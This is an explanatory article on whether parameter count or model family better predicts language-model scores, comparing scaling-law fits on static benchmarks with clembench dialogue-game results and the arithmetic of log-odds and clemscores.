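# Model size versus model family as sources of performance differences on benchmarks and interactive evaluations

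## What are model size, model family and interactive evaluation?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Models differ in size, which is the number of adjustable numbers inside them, and in origin, which covers who built them, what text they were trained on, and what further training they received. Both differences affect how well a model does on a test. Some tests are fixed lists of questions, while others require the model to act over several turns. Models of equal size can be much further apart on one kind of test than on the other.

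### Parameters, tokens and compute

The adjustable numbers are called weights or parameters, and their count, N, is the usual measure of size. Model names often include this count. Qwen3.5-2B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about two billion parameters. Papers differ in which parameters they count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the embedding parameters, which turn pieces of text into lists of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) includes them.

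Size is more ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Such a model has a total parameter count and a smaller active count, which covers only the parameters used for each piece of text. A model with 100 billion total parameters and 10 billion active ones needs roughly as much arithmetic per piece of text as an ordinary ("dense") model of 10 billion. Analysts can therefore correctly plot the mixture-of-experts model's size as either 100 billion or 10 billion parameters.

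The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D stands for the number of tokens a model goes through in training. Size and data together give an estimate of training compute, the arithmetic operations spent on training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, another 4N. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters.

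Chinchilla, a model DeepMind presented in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was roughly 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.88 × 10²³ operations. For Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the same formula gives 5.04 × 10²³. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives a figure for Gopher about 14% higher, 5.76 × 10²³.

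### How loss falls with scale

During pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, developers track its loss, a penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law, in which multiplying the number of parameters by a given factor cuts the loss by a given percentage, as long as data and compute are not the bottleneck. The exponent for parameters was 0.076, so doubling their number multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 16%. Data had a similar law with an exponent of 0.095.

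Hoffmann and colleagues put both influences into one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for finite training. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from experiments.

The two teams disagreed about how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and training tokens. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's results implied a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens, while Hoffmann's implied increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. Chinchilla was the test case, with 20 tokens per parameter compared with about one for Gopher. The dispute is over, but it still matters for reading charts of scores against size, because two models with the same N can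 have very different D and so differ several times over in compute.

Both laws also assume a single model family. Liu and colleagues define a scaling law as a relationship within one family, with architecture and training data held constant. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats such a law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ between experimental conditions. Neither formula predicts how a model from one developer will compare with a same-sized model from another.

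### From percentages to log-odds

Loss is not what most users care about. They look at benchmark scores, which are usually percentages of correct answers, and a percentage cannot keep rising in a straight line because it stops at 100. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets out the standard repair, which he takes from earlier work by Owen. It models the score as an S-shaped (logistic) function of the logarithm of compute. An equivalent procedure is to convert the score p, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

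log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On this scale the S-curve becomes a straight line, which an analyst can fit and compare across models.

Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. The odds are 0.675/0.325, or 2.08, and the natural logarithm of 2.08 is 0.73. Adding one unit of log-odds gives 1.73, which converts back to 85%. Another unit gives 94%. The two steps are equal in log-odds, but the first adds about 17 percentage points and the second about 9. A gain of a few points near 100% can thus represent as much progress as a much larger mid-range gain.

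The log-odds conversion works less well for very weak models. MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing earns about 25%, and these models' scores level off there instead of continuing to fall along the line. Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds.

### What counts as a family

A model family is ordinarily a set of models that share a developer and much of their data, architecture and training recipe, and that usually come in several sizes. Kearns gives Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, both from Meta, as members of one family. People also use the term more broadly or more narrowly, and a family in a narrower sense is part of a family in a broader sense.

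| Level | What members have in common | What can still differ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The organisation and its working methods | Data, architecture and recipe, from year to year | Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 |
| Generation | Most of the data, architecture and recipe | Parameter count | Llama 3.1 8B and 405B |
| Base model | The same weights after pretraining | All later training | Mistral 7B Instruct and OpenChat 3.5 |
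| Post-training recipe | Base model and tuning method | Details of the tuning data, from release to release | Successive versions of OpenChat 3.5 |

A base model is a model that has finished pretraining. It continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training teaches it those skills through example dialogues and reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred behaviour. When a developer publishes a base model's weights, anyone can post-train it, so a model can belong to one family by its base and another by its developer. OpenChat 3.5, for example, was developed by OpenChat from a Mistral base model. *How Many Parameters Does it Take to Change a Light Bulb?* (Bhavsar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) lists several chat models that different teams built on Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral, and several more built on Meta's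 Llama 2 70B.

The meaning of a "family effect" depends on how the analyst groups models. Grouping by base model puts OpenChat in the same family as Mistral's own chat model, so any difference between them counts as variation within the family. If the analyst groups by developer instead, the same difference counts as one between families. Neither grouping seems wrong in general, but a claim about families means little unless readers know which one was used.

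Size and family also tend to be correlated, which creates a risk of confounding. Confounding occurs when a third factor influences the outcome and is also linked to the supposed cause, so a simple comparison attributes that factor's effect to the supposed cause. For example, if the developers with the best data also build the largest models, a chart of score against size will overstate the effect of size.

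### Effort at answering time

Reasoning effort can also change a model's score, and it is separate from both size and family. Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and reasoning effort is the setting, often chosen by the user or developer, that controls how much they write. Higher effort gives the model more steps to work out or check an answer without changing its weights, but it uses more computation. A published score therefore describes a model at a particular reasoning effort.

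The reasoning setting is not always comparable between models. *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026) uses three language models as graders, two at "medium" reasoning and the third at its default. "Medium" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for different developers. Reasoning can also be turned off in some models. For example, Huq and Madhyastha (2026), in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good*, trained a small Qwen3.5 model in its non-thinking mode, which is that model's default.

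### Static and interactive tests

MMLU is a static benchmark, and so is BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks on which earlier language models did badly. In a static benchmark, the questions are fixed in advance, the model answers each one in a single turn, and a program compares the answer with a reference. An error on one question doesn't affect the next. This format makes the tests cheap to run and easy to repeat, but the questions may leak into training data over time.

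In an interactive evaluation, each move a model makes changes the situation it faces next. *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (Li, 2026) explains that the model must therefore also keep track of the state of play across turns, interpret feedback, and choose valid actions as the constraints change. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, feedback on one guess rules out letters for all later guesses. A model that knows thousands of five-letter words can still fail by repeating one that the game has just rejected.

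*A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) places game-based tests between static benchmarks and public arenas, where users chat with two models and vote for the better reply. Arenas are interactive, but nobody controls what the users ask. A game fixes the task and still lets the conversation develop. It needs no reference answers because the rules determine who has won. New instances are also fairly easy to generate.

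Their own suite, clembench, comes from the University of Potsdam. Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *clembench*. The first version included Taboo, three variants of Wordle, and a form-filling dialogue that tests whether the model remembers what it has told its partner. It also had a drawing game, in which one player dictates a grid of characters to the other, and a reference game, in which one player describes a grid for the other to pick out of three. Later versions added games such as Codenames and a text adventure. The reference game takes only one turn, so even this suite is not entirely interactive.

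### One game of Taboo

In Taboo, a describer has to convey a target word without using it or a few related words, and a guesser has up to three attempts to name it. The same model normally plays both roles, each with its own instructions and view of the conversation. All messages between the players go through a program called the Game Master, which prompts them in turn, checks each reply against the rules and passes on the part that the other player should see.

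Schlangen and colleagues print the opening of a game that Llama 3.1 405B played against itself. The Game Master gives the describer the target word "ugly", forbids "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive", and requires every clue to begin with "CLUE:". The describer follows these rules and describes something unpleasant to the eye that often makes a bad impression. The Game Master finds no violation, explains the game to the guesser and forwards the clue. The guesser answers "eyesore", using its own required tag, "GUESS:". The Game Master reports the wrong guess to the describer and asks for another clue.

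The researchers wrote a version of the same game to show how people would play it, and this version lasts one round longer. The describer adds that the word concerns a quality, not a nuisance, and the guesser correctly guesses "ugly". Taboo awards 100/t points for a correct guess in turn t, so a correct guess in the second turn earns 50 points. Three wrong guesses earn 0.

The game can also end before anyone has guessed. Chalamalasetti and colleagues show a case in which the Game Master aborted the game because the describer's message did not begin with "CLUE:". The same slip would have ended the "ugly" game, however good the clue. An aborted game gets no quality score, rather than a zero, and lowers the share of games played. The rule is deliberately strict, to separate the ability to follow the format from the ability to play well.

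### Computing the clemscore

The clemscore combines the two abilities:

clemscore = (average % played × average quality) / 100

Suppose a model starts four games of Taboo. It breaks the format in one, wins one on the first turn (100 points), wins one on the second (50) and loses one (0). It has played 75% of its games, with an average quality of 50 over those three, so it scores 75 × 50 / 100 = 37.5. For the whole suite, clembench calculates the percentage played and the quality for each game, averages each figure across games, then multiplies the two averages and divides by 100. Li reports that the untuned Qwen3.5-2B played 27.22% with a quality of 39.20, which gives a clemscore of 10.67.

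The clemscore multiplies the percentage of games a model finishes without breaking the rules by the quality of its play in those games, so models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that usually follows the rules but plays badly, finishing 90% of its games at a quality of 30, gets 27. So does a model that finishes only 30% of its games but plays those well, at a quality of 90.

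The order of averaging also matters. In a suite of two games, a model might complete every episode of one with a quality of 0 and only a tenth of the episodes of the other with a quality of 100. Its averages would be 55% played and a quality of 50, for a clemscore of 27.5. Multiplying within each game before averaging would give 5. A few completed episodes in one game can therefore raise the total considerably, so it is worth checking the played and quality figures for each game before giving much weight to a difference between two models.

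## How well does parameter count predict scores on static benchmarks?

Owen's 2024 logistic law used one curve for models from all developers, so it predicted a model's score from training compute alone. Kearns reports that the logistic shape gave Owen the most accurate predictions, while straight lines did poorly. Later researchers mostly treat this law as a baseline. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it as an example of a law with no family information, whereas *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lets families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A shared curve has the practical advantage of not requiring separate coefficients for each family. In *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues warn that predictions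 may suffer when an analyst estimates those coefficients from only three to five models.

### One curve for 4,395 models

Kearns refitted Owen's law with parameter count in place of compute. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025, and covered 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The sample contained 4,395 models, on a leaderboard whose entries ran from under one billion parameters to over 140 billion. All the tasks were multiple choice, so Kearns used a version of the curve that levels off at the score of a random guesser:

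score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(ln N − b)))

Here c is the guessing rate, b is the value of ln N at which a model's score is halfway between the guessing rate and a perfect score, and a sets how steeply scores rise around that point. A task with two options has c = 0.5, so the halfway score is 75%.

Parameter count predicted scores much better on some tasks than on others. It accounted for 52% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.52) on the best-fitting task, Ruin Names, where models look for the funniest small change to the name of a film or band. On Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, it accounted for 12%. The amount of training data may explain some of the remaining variance.

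Kearns also set aside the top fifth of scores on each task and tried to predict them from parameter count, using a curve fitted to the rest. On a scale close to log-odds, the average squared error was 1.70 for the scores used in fitting and 3.56 for those set aside. One task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for much of the increase, and without it the average for the set-aside scores is 2.35. Splitting by score also makes prediction from size harder, because it puts models that do unusually well for their size into the top fifth, and a curve based on size alone will underestimate their scores. But on the same split, two methods that used each model's scores on the other 18 tasks had average errors of only 1.16 and 1.47. This suggests that a model's results on other tasks provide useful information that its parameter count does not.

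### Adding training tokens and design choices

Liu and colleagues measured how much more accurately they could predict a model's benchmark scores by using information beyond its size and number of training tokens. They collected 92 base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and gathered their scores on 12 benchmarks. Their main predictor combined many small decision trees, each of which sorts models into groups by thresholds, such as a certain number of parameters. One version used only the parameter and token counts, while the other could also use features of the architecture and the training data.

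To test the predictors, they hid a third of the models at a time, trained on the other two thirds, and measured the average error on the hidden models. They repeated this with 50 random seeds. As simpler alternatives, they also tried always guessing the median score and fitting a log-linear function of parameters and tokens. The table gives the average errors in percentage points for the benchmarks scored by accuracy. The MMLU results are for the version with five worked examples.

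| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Median guess | Log-linear fit | Trees, size and tokens | Trees, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Answer school science questions | 13.23 | 4.91 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
| HellaSwag | Pick a plausible continuation | 12.26 | 4.29 | 3.93 | 3.18 |
| Winogrande | Work out what a word refers to | 10.14 | 3.99 | 3.39 | 3.09 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
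| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| Lambada | Supply the last word of a passage | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

On ARC Challenge, guessing the median score gives an average error of 13.2 points. Predicting from model size and training tokens reduces the error to 4.4 points, and adding the other features reduces it only to 3.7. Scale reduces the error less on Lambada than on ARC Challenge, and the other features reduce it more. Across all the benchmarks, adding these features cuts the error by about 3% (on MathQA, a maths test) to 28% (on Lambada), and every improvement was statistically significant.

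The errors on TruthfulQA are small mainly because the models' scores hardly differ, so guessing the median comes within 3.7 points. Liu and colleagues fitted a power law in parameters and tokens to each benchmark. It explained 29% of the variance on TruthfulQA, compared with 85% on GSM8K and 82% on ARC Challenge.

The modest gain from extra features does not show that families matter little, because models in one family often share a token count, and trees trained only on parameter and token counts can therefore partly identify the family. The random splits make this easier by placing similar models in both the training and test sets. Of the 92 models, 17 belong to the Pythia family from the research group EleutherAI, and 16 of these form same-size pairs, with one model trained on the original text and the other on a version without duplicate documents. One model in a pair can end up in the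 training set and the other in the test set. The errors in the table therefore apply to new models that resemble those already in the database, and are probably too low for a model from an unfamiliar developer.

### What the data mix changes at a fixed size

Many developers don't publish the make-up of their training data, so Liu and colleagues also estimated it from text the models generated. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each base model with an empty prompt, then used GPT-4o-mini to sort them into categories such as web pages, code and books. For models with known training data, the estimated share of web text correlated strongly with the actual share (r = 0.92), but the correlation for books was much weaker (r = 0.37).

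The share of code in the training data was an important predictor. Models trained on more than about 20–25% code tended to do better on HumanEval but worse on ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, Winogrande and Lambada. A share of 15–25% seemed to balance performance on HumanEval with performance on the other four. Models that produced more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA.

Architecture mattered less. After adjusting for model size, training tokens and the tendency of noisy estimates to look large, Liu and colleagues associated rotary position encoding (a way of representing word order) with 1.5 extra points and grouped-query attention (a memory-saving design) with 3.4. Newer models tend to use these designs, so some of the advantage may come from newer models being better in general.

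Comparisons between released models cannot show that code caused these differences, because developers who train on more code may differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their own 460-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens each, changing only the data mix. Raising the share of code from 10% to 25% cut the loss on HumanEval from 1.533 to 1.331 and raised the loss on Lambada slightly, from 3.406 to 3.426. Most of the improvement on HumanEval came by 20%, where the loss was 1.350.

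The test of web text was less convincing. TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 28.9% to 28.0% as the share of web text rose from 30% to 90%, a difference of about seven questions out of 817, and the loss measure did not move steadily in one direction. The models were also small and only about a tenth of the way through a full training run. The results support the claim that a different mix of code and text can change scores at the same size and token count, but they give little idea of how large the effect would be in a model a hundred times bigger.

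### Nine open models in 2026

The database contains only six models above 50 billion parameters, three from Meta and three from Alibaba, so it provides little evidence for separating the effects of size and developer in that range. It also excludes mixture-of-experts models and all post-trained models.

Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) provide a more current comparison in *JFinBench*. Their benchmark has 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese finance exams, in subjects such as accounting, tax and banking. They tested 12 recent models without tools, giving each question in a single call and running every model three times. The three proprietary models took the top three places. The other nine were open-weight models from six developers, with public parameter counts.

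Among those nine, the correlation between total parameters and overall score was 0.82, which corresponds to about 67% of the variance. Total parameters are a sensible measure here because the exams depend heavily on factual knowledge, which a model stores in its weights. Missing or wrong knowledge was the most common cause of failure for most models. A test like this probably favours large models more than a test of reasoning would.

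Nine models are very few for estimating a correlation. The standard 95% confidence interval around 0.82 runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.96. That interval assumes the models are independent, but three are Kimi models from Moonshot AI, two of which share a base model, and two are MiMo models from Xiaomi. The data make a positive relationship likely, but they cannot establish whether it is moderate or very strong, or separate the effect of size from that of the developer.

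Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of Kimi K3 with more post-training and the same 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored 83.4%, and K3 scored 79.9%. Size cannot explain the 3.5-point gain, but the exact gain is uncertain because K3's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scored 73.1%, higher than three models with about twice as many parameters, MiMo-V2.6-Pro (62.1%), Kimi K2.6 (59.1%) and Mistral Large 4 (58.2%). These gaps of 11 to 15 points are much too large to be noise from repeated runs. They may be partly due to MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Mistral Large 4 sometimes reasoning until they reached the output limit without giving an answer. Sugiura and colleagues do not list Kimi K2.6 among the models with this problem, yet it trailed by 14 points.

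The open models' scores were closer together when the models could use a terminal and search the web. They ranged from 75% to 93% with the best available agent software for each model, compared with 51% to 83% without tools. DeepSeek's model scored 91.5%, about the same as Kimi K3 (91.0%), which has roughly five times as many parameters. Part of the larger models' advantage on these exams seems to have come from stored knowledge that a smaller model could look up.

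### How often a single task follows a curve

An overall score can rise smoothly even when scores on individual tasks do not. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) analyzed results from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of several sizes on several collections of text. Of the 46 tasks they checked, 18 (39%) showed a linear relationship between performance and a simple transformation of the pretraining loss.

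On some of the other 28 tasks, performance worsened as the loss improved, or rose and then fell. Others showed no trend or were very noisy, and still others improved suddenly after a long flat stretch. These jumps are especially hard to forecast because results from small models show little sign of them.

Lourie and colleagues used loss as the predictor because earlier work had found it more stable than parameter count. Models of different sizes tend to score alike on a task if they have reached the same loss. Using parameter count would probably not have made more of the tasks predictable. The models they compared were also trained under similar conditions, unlike those on a public leaderboard.

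The 39% figure depends on the experimental set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, and found that the shape of the trend could change. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. The studies used different architectures and prompts, and Gadre's version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but not in Magnusson's, because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregular tasks might also look more regular with a broader set of models.

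Even where scores follow a scaling curve, forecasts are less reliable for models trained with far more compute than those used to fit it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a compute law to lower-compute models and used it to predict the highest-compute model's result on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When it included only models below that range, the errors grew and the fitted coefficients became unreliable.

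### A single task, a pair of models and an average

The rule that larger models score higher is weak for any single task unless someone has checked it on that task. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variance on the tasks Kearns examined, and more than half of the tasks Lourie and colleagues examined did not follow a predictable curve.

The correlation between log size and score gives the approximate probability that the larger of two models scores higher. If log size and score are jointly normally distributed with correlation r, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π for a randomly chosen pair. The correlation of 0.82 on JFinBench gives about 81%. Kearns's best-fitting task, Ruin Names, gives about 76%, and Web of Lies gives about 61%, compared with 50% by chance.

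These odds include pairs with a huge difference in size, and they fall towards 50% as the sizes get closer. If size and training tokens predict each model's ARC Challenge score to within 4.4 points on average, as in Liu, and the errors for two models are independent, the predicted gap between them is off by about 6 points. A predicted lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one model will score higher than the other.

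An average over many tasks is more dependable because the quirks of individual tasks partly cancel out. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that parameter count explained. A model that beats the expectation for its size on one task therefore tends to do so on others. With this correlation, averaging over the 19 tasks removes only about half of the variance in the leftover differences, compared with about 95% if they were independent, and adding more tasks of the same kind would hardly help. Better data or training shared across a family could produce this correlation, but so could more training tokens, which Kearns's curve did not account for.

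## Do same-size models differ more in interactive games than on benchmarks?

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models on both benchmarks and interactive games. The models have 7 to 72 billion parameters and come from four families: OLMo 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5 (7B, 32B and 72B) and Falcon3 (10B). The published scores also include a smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. All the models scored above 70% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

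The static tests were MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The interactive tests were seven clembench games: Taboo, the reference game, the drawing game, the form-filling dialogue and three versions of Wordle. The Wordle versions were plain Wordle, Wordle with a clue, and Wordle with a critic, another player who comments on each guess. The researchers did not use chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering.

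Momentè and colleagues conclude that games are better than standard benchmarks at telling models apart. Central to this claim are the comparisons between Llama 8B and Llama 70B, which differ in size, and between Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, which are almost the same size but belong to different families. The table gives these models' scores in percent, along with those of Qwen 7B.

| Test | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B |
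|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.1 | 77.6 | 66.5 | 82.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.1 | 69.2 | 53.7 | 72.6 |
| Taboo | 46.9 | 69.4 | 30.6 | 70.6 |
| Reference game | 49.4 | 77.8 | 44.4 | 71.7 |
| Form-filling dialogue | 42.9 | 89.9 | 0 | 48.0 |
| Drawing game | 7.1 | 47.1 | 0 | 16.3 |
| Wordle | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wordle with clue | 26.8 | 29.9 | 1.7 | 38.3 |
| Wordle with critic | 8.3 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 35.8 |
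| Average of the seven games | 25.9 | 48.9 | 11.4 | 40.1 |

Llama 70B and Qwen 72B differ by 9 points in average game score, more than on MMLU (5 points) or BIG-Bench Hard (3 points). But Llama 8B and Llama 70B also differ more in the games, by 23 points compared with 15 on MMLU and 19 on BIG-Bench Hard. The gap between families is 38% as large as the gap between sizes in the games, 35% on MMLU and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. These figures give no reason to think that size matters less in interactive games than on static benchmarks.

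The 9-point average also combines gaps in opposite directions. Llama 70B leads by 42 points in the form-filling dialogue and by 31 in the drawing game, while Qwen 72B leads by 8 and 11 points in the two easier versions of Wordle. Without the form-filling dialogue and the drawing game, Qwen would lead on average by 43 to 41, so which model ranks higher depends on which games the suite contains.

The static tests would also have been a poor guide for choosing between these families. At both sizes, Qwen beats Llama on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard but has a lower average score in the games. Llama 8B scores 3 points lower than Qwen 7B on MMLU but more than twice as high in the games.

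### Larger models, but not always better play

Momentè and colleagues also state that scaling up a model does not guarantee gains in interactive tests. For example, Qwen 72B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen 32B and scores 9 points higher on MMLU, but the two are within a point of each other in Taboo, the reference game and the form-filling dialogue. In the form-filling dialogue, both score about 48%, not far above Llama 8B's 43%. OLMo 13B scores higher than OLMo 7B in Taboo (32% against 16%) but lower in the reference game (33% against 38%).

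A larger model is not guaranteed to do better in the games, but the usual gain can still be large. The gain from Llama 8B to Llama 70B is larger in most of the games than on either benchmark. The study is therefore not evidence that developers cannot improve interactive performance by building larger models.

The two Llama models also differ in more than size. The smaller is Llama 3.1 and the larger is Llama 3.3, a later release, so Meta's post-training changed along with the parameter count. Some of the 23-point gain in the games may come from the change in post-training.

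The Qwen models avoid this problem because all three belong to the same generation. From Qwen 7B to Qwen 72B, the average game score rises by 29 points, compared with 16 on MMLU and 19 on BIG-Bench Hard. The games are thus at least as sensitive to size here as in the Llama comparison. But this is only one family, and Qwen 7B scores zero in three of the seven games, which leaves unusually large room for improvement.

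### Ratios and odds ratios

Whether models differ more in a game than on a benchmark depends partly on the scale. Suppose two models score 68% and 85% on a test with four answer options, and 20% and 50% in a game. The higher score is 1.25 times the lower one on the test and 2.5 times the lower one in the game, so the game seems to separate the models far more.

Much of this difference comes from guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a perfect score is only four times what random guessing earns. In a game, a model that knows nothing usually scores close to zero, so the ratio between a better model's score and its score can be extremely large. Ratios of raw scores therefore make models look more different on tests where guessing earns almost nothing.

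Odds ratios, which divide one model's odds by the other's, treat the two tests more evenly:

- test: (0.85/0.15) / (0.68/0.32) = 5.67 / 2.13 ≈ 2.7
- game: (0.50/0.50) / (0.20/0.80) = 1 / 0.25 = 4

The game still separates the models more than the test does, but by a factor of 1.5 rather than 2. Correcting for guessing reduces this factor further. If guessing alone scores 25%, the odds of a score p become (p − 0.25)/(1 − p), and the odds ratio on the test rises to about 3.0.

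The next table gives simple odds ratios for the scores that Momentè and colleagues published. It leaves out plain Wordle because scores of zero have no usable odds.

| Test | Llama 70B against Llama 8B | Llama 70B against Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.0 | 1.4 (Qwen ahead) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.2 | 1.2 (Qwen ahead) |
| Taboo | 2.6 | 1.1 (Qwen ahead) |
| Reference game | 3.6 | 1.4 (Llama ahead) |
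| Form-filling dialogue | 11.8 | 9.6 (Llama ahead) |
| Drawing game | 11.7 | 4.6 (Llama ahead) |
| Wordle with clue | 1.2 | 1.5 (Qwen ahead) |
| Wordle with critic | 3.7 | 1.7 (Qwen ahead) |

After the change of scale, five of the six games are still more sensitive to model size than the benchmarks are. Only two, the form-filling dialogue and the drawing game, are clearly more sensitive to model family. In the other four, the two large models differ about as much as they do on the benchmarks.

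The evidence for larger same-size gaps in games is stronger among small models. The odds ratio between Llama 8B and Qwen 7B is about 1.2 on each benchmark, but in Llama's favour it is 2.0 in Taboo and 2.6 in Wordle with a critic. In the form-filling dialogue, Llama 8B scores 43% and Qwen 7B scores 0%. Odds have no literal meaning for game scores, which are not shares of correct answers, and odds ratios become unstable when a score is close to zero. Still, the two models would be further apart in the games than on MMLU on almost any reasonable scale.

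### A score that multiplies two abilities

Clembench's scoring also widens gaps between models because, unlike MMLU's, it multiplies the share of games a model finishes by the quality of its play. If one model finishes 60% of its games with a quality of 50, and another finishes 90% with a quality of 75, the second is 1.5 times as good on each measure but scores 67.5 against 30, or 2.25 times as high.

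The appendix to Momentè and colleagues' paper describes the score as quality divided by the share of games played to completion, rather than multiplied by it. This appears to be a mistake, because division would reward a model for breaking the rules more often. A model that finished half its games with a quality of 60 would score 120%.

The published scores give only this product for each game, so we can't tell whether Llama 70B's 42-point lead in the form-filling dialogue comes from keeping to the required format, playing better, or both. A developer could probably fix a formatting problem with modest extra tuning, but weak play may be harder to fix.

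### Demanding formats hurt small models more

Older experiments provide evidence that the format of a test affects small models more than large ones. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the concept of task demands from developmental psychology, where it refers to difficulties a task adds beyond the ability it is supposed to measure. Young children, for example, sometimes have that ability but fail the task because they misunderstand the question or cannot hold all its parts in memory.

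Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from five families, Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. They measured each ability in an undemanding and a demanding way:

- For two kinds of reasoning, the undemanding method compared the probabilities that a model assigned to a few given answers. The demanding method required the model to write the answer itself. One set of problems asked for the next digits in a pattern, and the other consisted of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.
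- For grammar, the undemanding method checked whether the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. The demanding method showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical.
- For word prediction, the undemanding method read off the probability of the last word of a passage. The demanding method first asked the model, in words, which word was likely to come next.

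The demanding methods generally produced lower scores. Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two methods, using log-odds for three of the abilities and log-probabilities for word prediction. The gap tended to be smaller in larger models. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between families, this trend was significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for the trick questions. The main exception was Pythia, whose gap stayed about the same across sizes on the reasoning tasks and on grammar. Hu and Frank suspect the reason is that the Pythia models were trained on only about 207 billion tokens, roughly a tenth as many as the other models for which they had figures.

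These were single-turn tests of models without post-training, so the results do not transfer directly to dialogue games. But they suggest why the games separated small models from large ones so well. Momentè and colleagues scored MMLU with the undemanding method, comparing the probabilities of the given answers. In the games, the models had to write every move in an exact format. The comparison between MMLU and the games therefore changes both the number of turns and the demands of the format.

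The reference game helps a little to separate the effect of multiple turns from that of written answers, because it takes only one turn but still requires a written answer. Its odds ratio for size is 3.6, higher than those of both benchmarks and of Taboo, which lasts up to three turns. That would be expected if having to write answers in a strict format caused part of the sensitivity to size. A better test would have the same models answer MMLU questions in writing, with a penalty for any answer in the wrong format.

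Training can also change the gap between demanding and undemanding methods at a fixed model size. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and the gap narrowed as training went on. Two models of the same size can therefore differ more in a demanding format because one has trained for longer. Post-training, the subject of the next section, may also cause such differences.

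### What the games correlate with

Momentè and colleagues also gave the models tests inspired by human psychology. They report that working memory and social and emotional skills correlate more with performance in games than on benchmarks, while causal and logical reasoning correlate with both. In the working-memory test, the model reads a series of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter three steps earlier. In the emotional-intelligence test, it rates what a character in a short dialogue is feeling.

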